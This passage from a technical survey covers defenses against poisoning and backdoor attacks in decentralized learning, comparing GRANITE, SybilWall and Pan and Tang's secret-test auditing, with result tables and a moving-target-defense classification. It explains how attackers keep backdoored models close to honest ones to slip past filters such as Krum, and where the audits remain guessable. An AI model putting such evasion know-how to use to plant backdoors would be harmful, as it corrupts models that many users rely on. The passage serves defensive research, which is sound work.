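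Belal and colleagues found that GRANITE withstood up to 30 percent malicious nodes in tests with non-IID data, two strong poisoning attacks and various degrees of flooding. They compared it with BASALT, an earlier protocol for choosing peers. *AUPE* reports that BASALT becomes less effective once more than 20 percent of nodes are malicious.

GRANITE assumes that nodes know the total number of attackers or a safe upper limit, and that each node starts with at least one honest contact. Heavy poisoning is acceptable during its warm-up because training can recover from untargeted attacks later. That reasoning does not apply to backdoors, which honest training does little to remove and which Belal and colleagues did not include. A warm-up would also be a serious problem in experiments as short as the 2024 framework's ten rounds.

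Attackers who behave well for thousands of rounds and then start flooding should gain nothing against a growing record, because the node has already recorded everyone. Methods that count how often identifiers appear lack this advantage. But the record grows with the network, whereas *Hopper* uses a fixed amount of memory.

Fake identities would defeat GRANITE's calculation. If the 30 attackers could pose as 630 nodes, they would make up 90 percent of the candidates even after a node had found all 70 honest ones. Belal and colleagues exclude this case, and Vaishnav and colleagues assume a fixed set of nodes with permanent identities. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) addresses it with a system called SybilWall, in which nodes pass on records of other nodes' past models so that each node can compare more than its neighbors' models. Records from nearby nodes spread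 most. The design assumes that fake identities scattered thinly over the network do little harm, because their influence fades with distance.

### Secret tests for hidden backdoors

Pan and Tang (2026) address the gap that matters most for the 2024 framework, backdoors that barely change a model's parameters or its loss. Their auditing nodes run each received model on inputs of their own and look for three signs:

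- The model is confident about meaningless input, such as random noise. An honest model should find all classes about equally likely, while a backdoored one may favor the attacker's target.
- Its predictions change sharply when the auditor adds a little noise to its internal representation of an ordinary input. Pan and Tang expect this from an attacker who has trained the model to appear unsure about meaningless input.
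- A few of its neurons respond far more strongly than the rest, as they might if a faint trigger has to override everything else.

The auditor measures how far each model is from the median on these tests and converts that distance into a trust score, which it updates over time. It then randomly picks neighbors for auditing and averaging, favoring trusted ones but occasionally returning to those it has neglected.

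In a network of 20 nodes, only four were auditors. The others gave their auditing neighbors 45 percent of the weight, themselves 50 percent and all other neighbors 5 percent. Pan and Tang tested two kinds of network, one with a few highly connected hubs and one in which all nodes had the same number of links. The tasks were classifying sentences from medical abstracts and recognizing traffic signs. These are the attack success rates (ASR) and accuracies with 30 percent malicious nodes, first for the network with hubs and then for the even one:

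| Method | Text, ASR | Text, accuracy | Signs, ASR | Signs, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 59% / 75% | 71% / 70% | 60% / 73% | 79% / 79% |
| Krum | 40% / 36% | 71% / 71% | 67% / 77% | 76% / 75% |
| TrimmedMean | 46% / 40% | 72% / 72% | 27% / 22% | 78% / 79% |
| FLAME (clusters models) | 12% / 7% | 62% / 62% | 10% / 14% | 74% / 73% |
| Active auditing | 10% / 19% | 71% / 69% | 4% / 5% | 85% / 86% |

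Auditing was clearly best on traffic signs. On text, FLAME stopped more backdoors than auditing in the even network, but its accuracy was 6 to 9 percentage points lower. On text in the network with hubs, placing the auditors well instead of randomly reduced the attack success rate from 29 to 10 percent.

The attackers adapted these backdoors to evade filters such as Krum by keeping their models close to honest ones in distance or direction, but they did not try to evade the audit. Pan and Tang argue that secret tests make such evasion practically impossible. However, two of their three meaningless images are fixed patterns described in the paper, a checkerboard and a color shift, so only the random one is secret. They ran no experiment with an attacker who knows the kinds of tests the auditors use.

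The experiments also kept malicious nodes to fewer than half of each auditor's neighbors, as a median-based defense requires. Ordinary nodes depend so heavily on auditors that an attacker would gain a lot by capturing one, and well-placed auditors are easier to guess. Pan and Tang do not describe an uneven division of the data, and they acknowledge that their tests may no longer distinguish an unusual honest model from a malicious one when the data is extremely non-IID.

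### Which of these systems are moving target defenses?

The three design questions of what moves, how and when, together with the requirement of random movement, separate the systems as follows:

| System | What moves | How it chooses | When | Is it an MTD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework | Neighbors and aggregation rule | Scores for neighbors, random draw for the rule | Every round or after an alarm | Yes for the rule, only loosely for neighbors |
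| DMTT | Neighbors | Devices move, then the highest scores win | Every round | No, it only shares the changing topology |
| GRANITE | Neighbors and strictness of the rule | A ranking particular to each node | Every round | Yes, while neighbors keep changing |
| Active auditing | Neighbors tested and averaged, some test inputs | Random draw that favors trusted nodes | Every round | Yes at the auditors, although links stay fixed |

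DMTT's topology changes because people carry the devices around, not as a deliberate defense. An attacker who can estimate the scores a node uses to choose peers can predict its choices. In GRANITE, attackers cannot influence a node's ranking, but if the ranking stays the same, the node's neighbors stop changing once it has heard of every other node. GRANITE's nodes would have to renew their rankings from time to time to remain a moving target.
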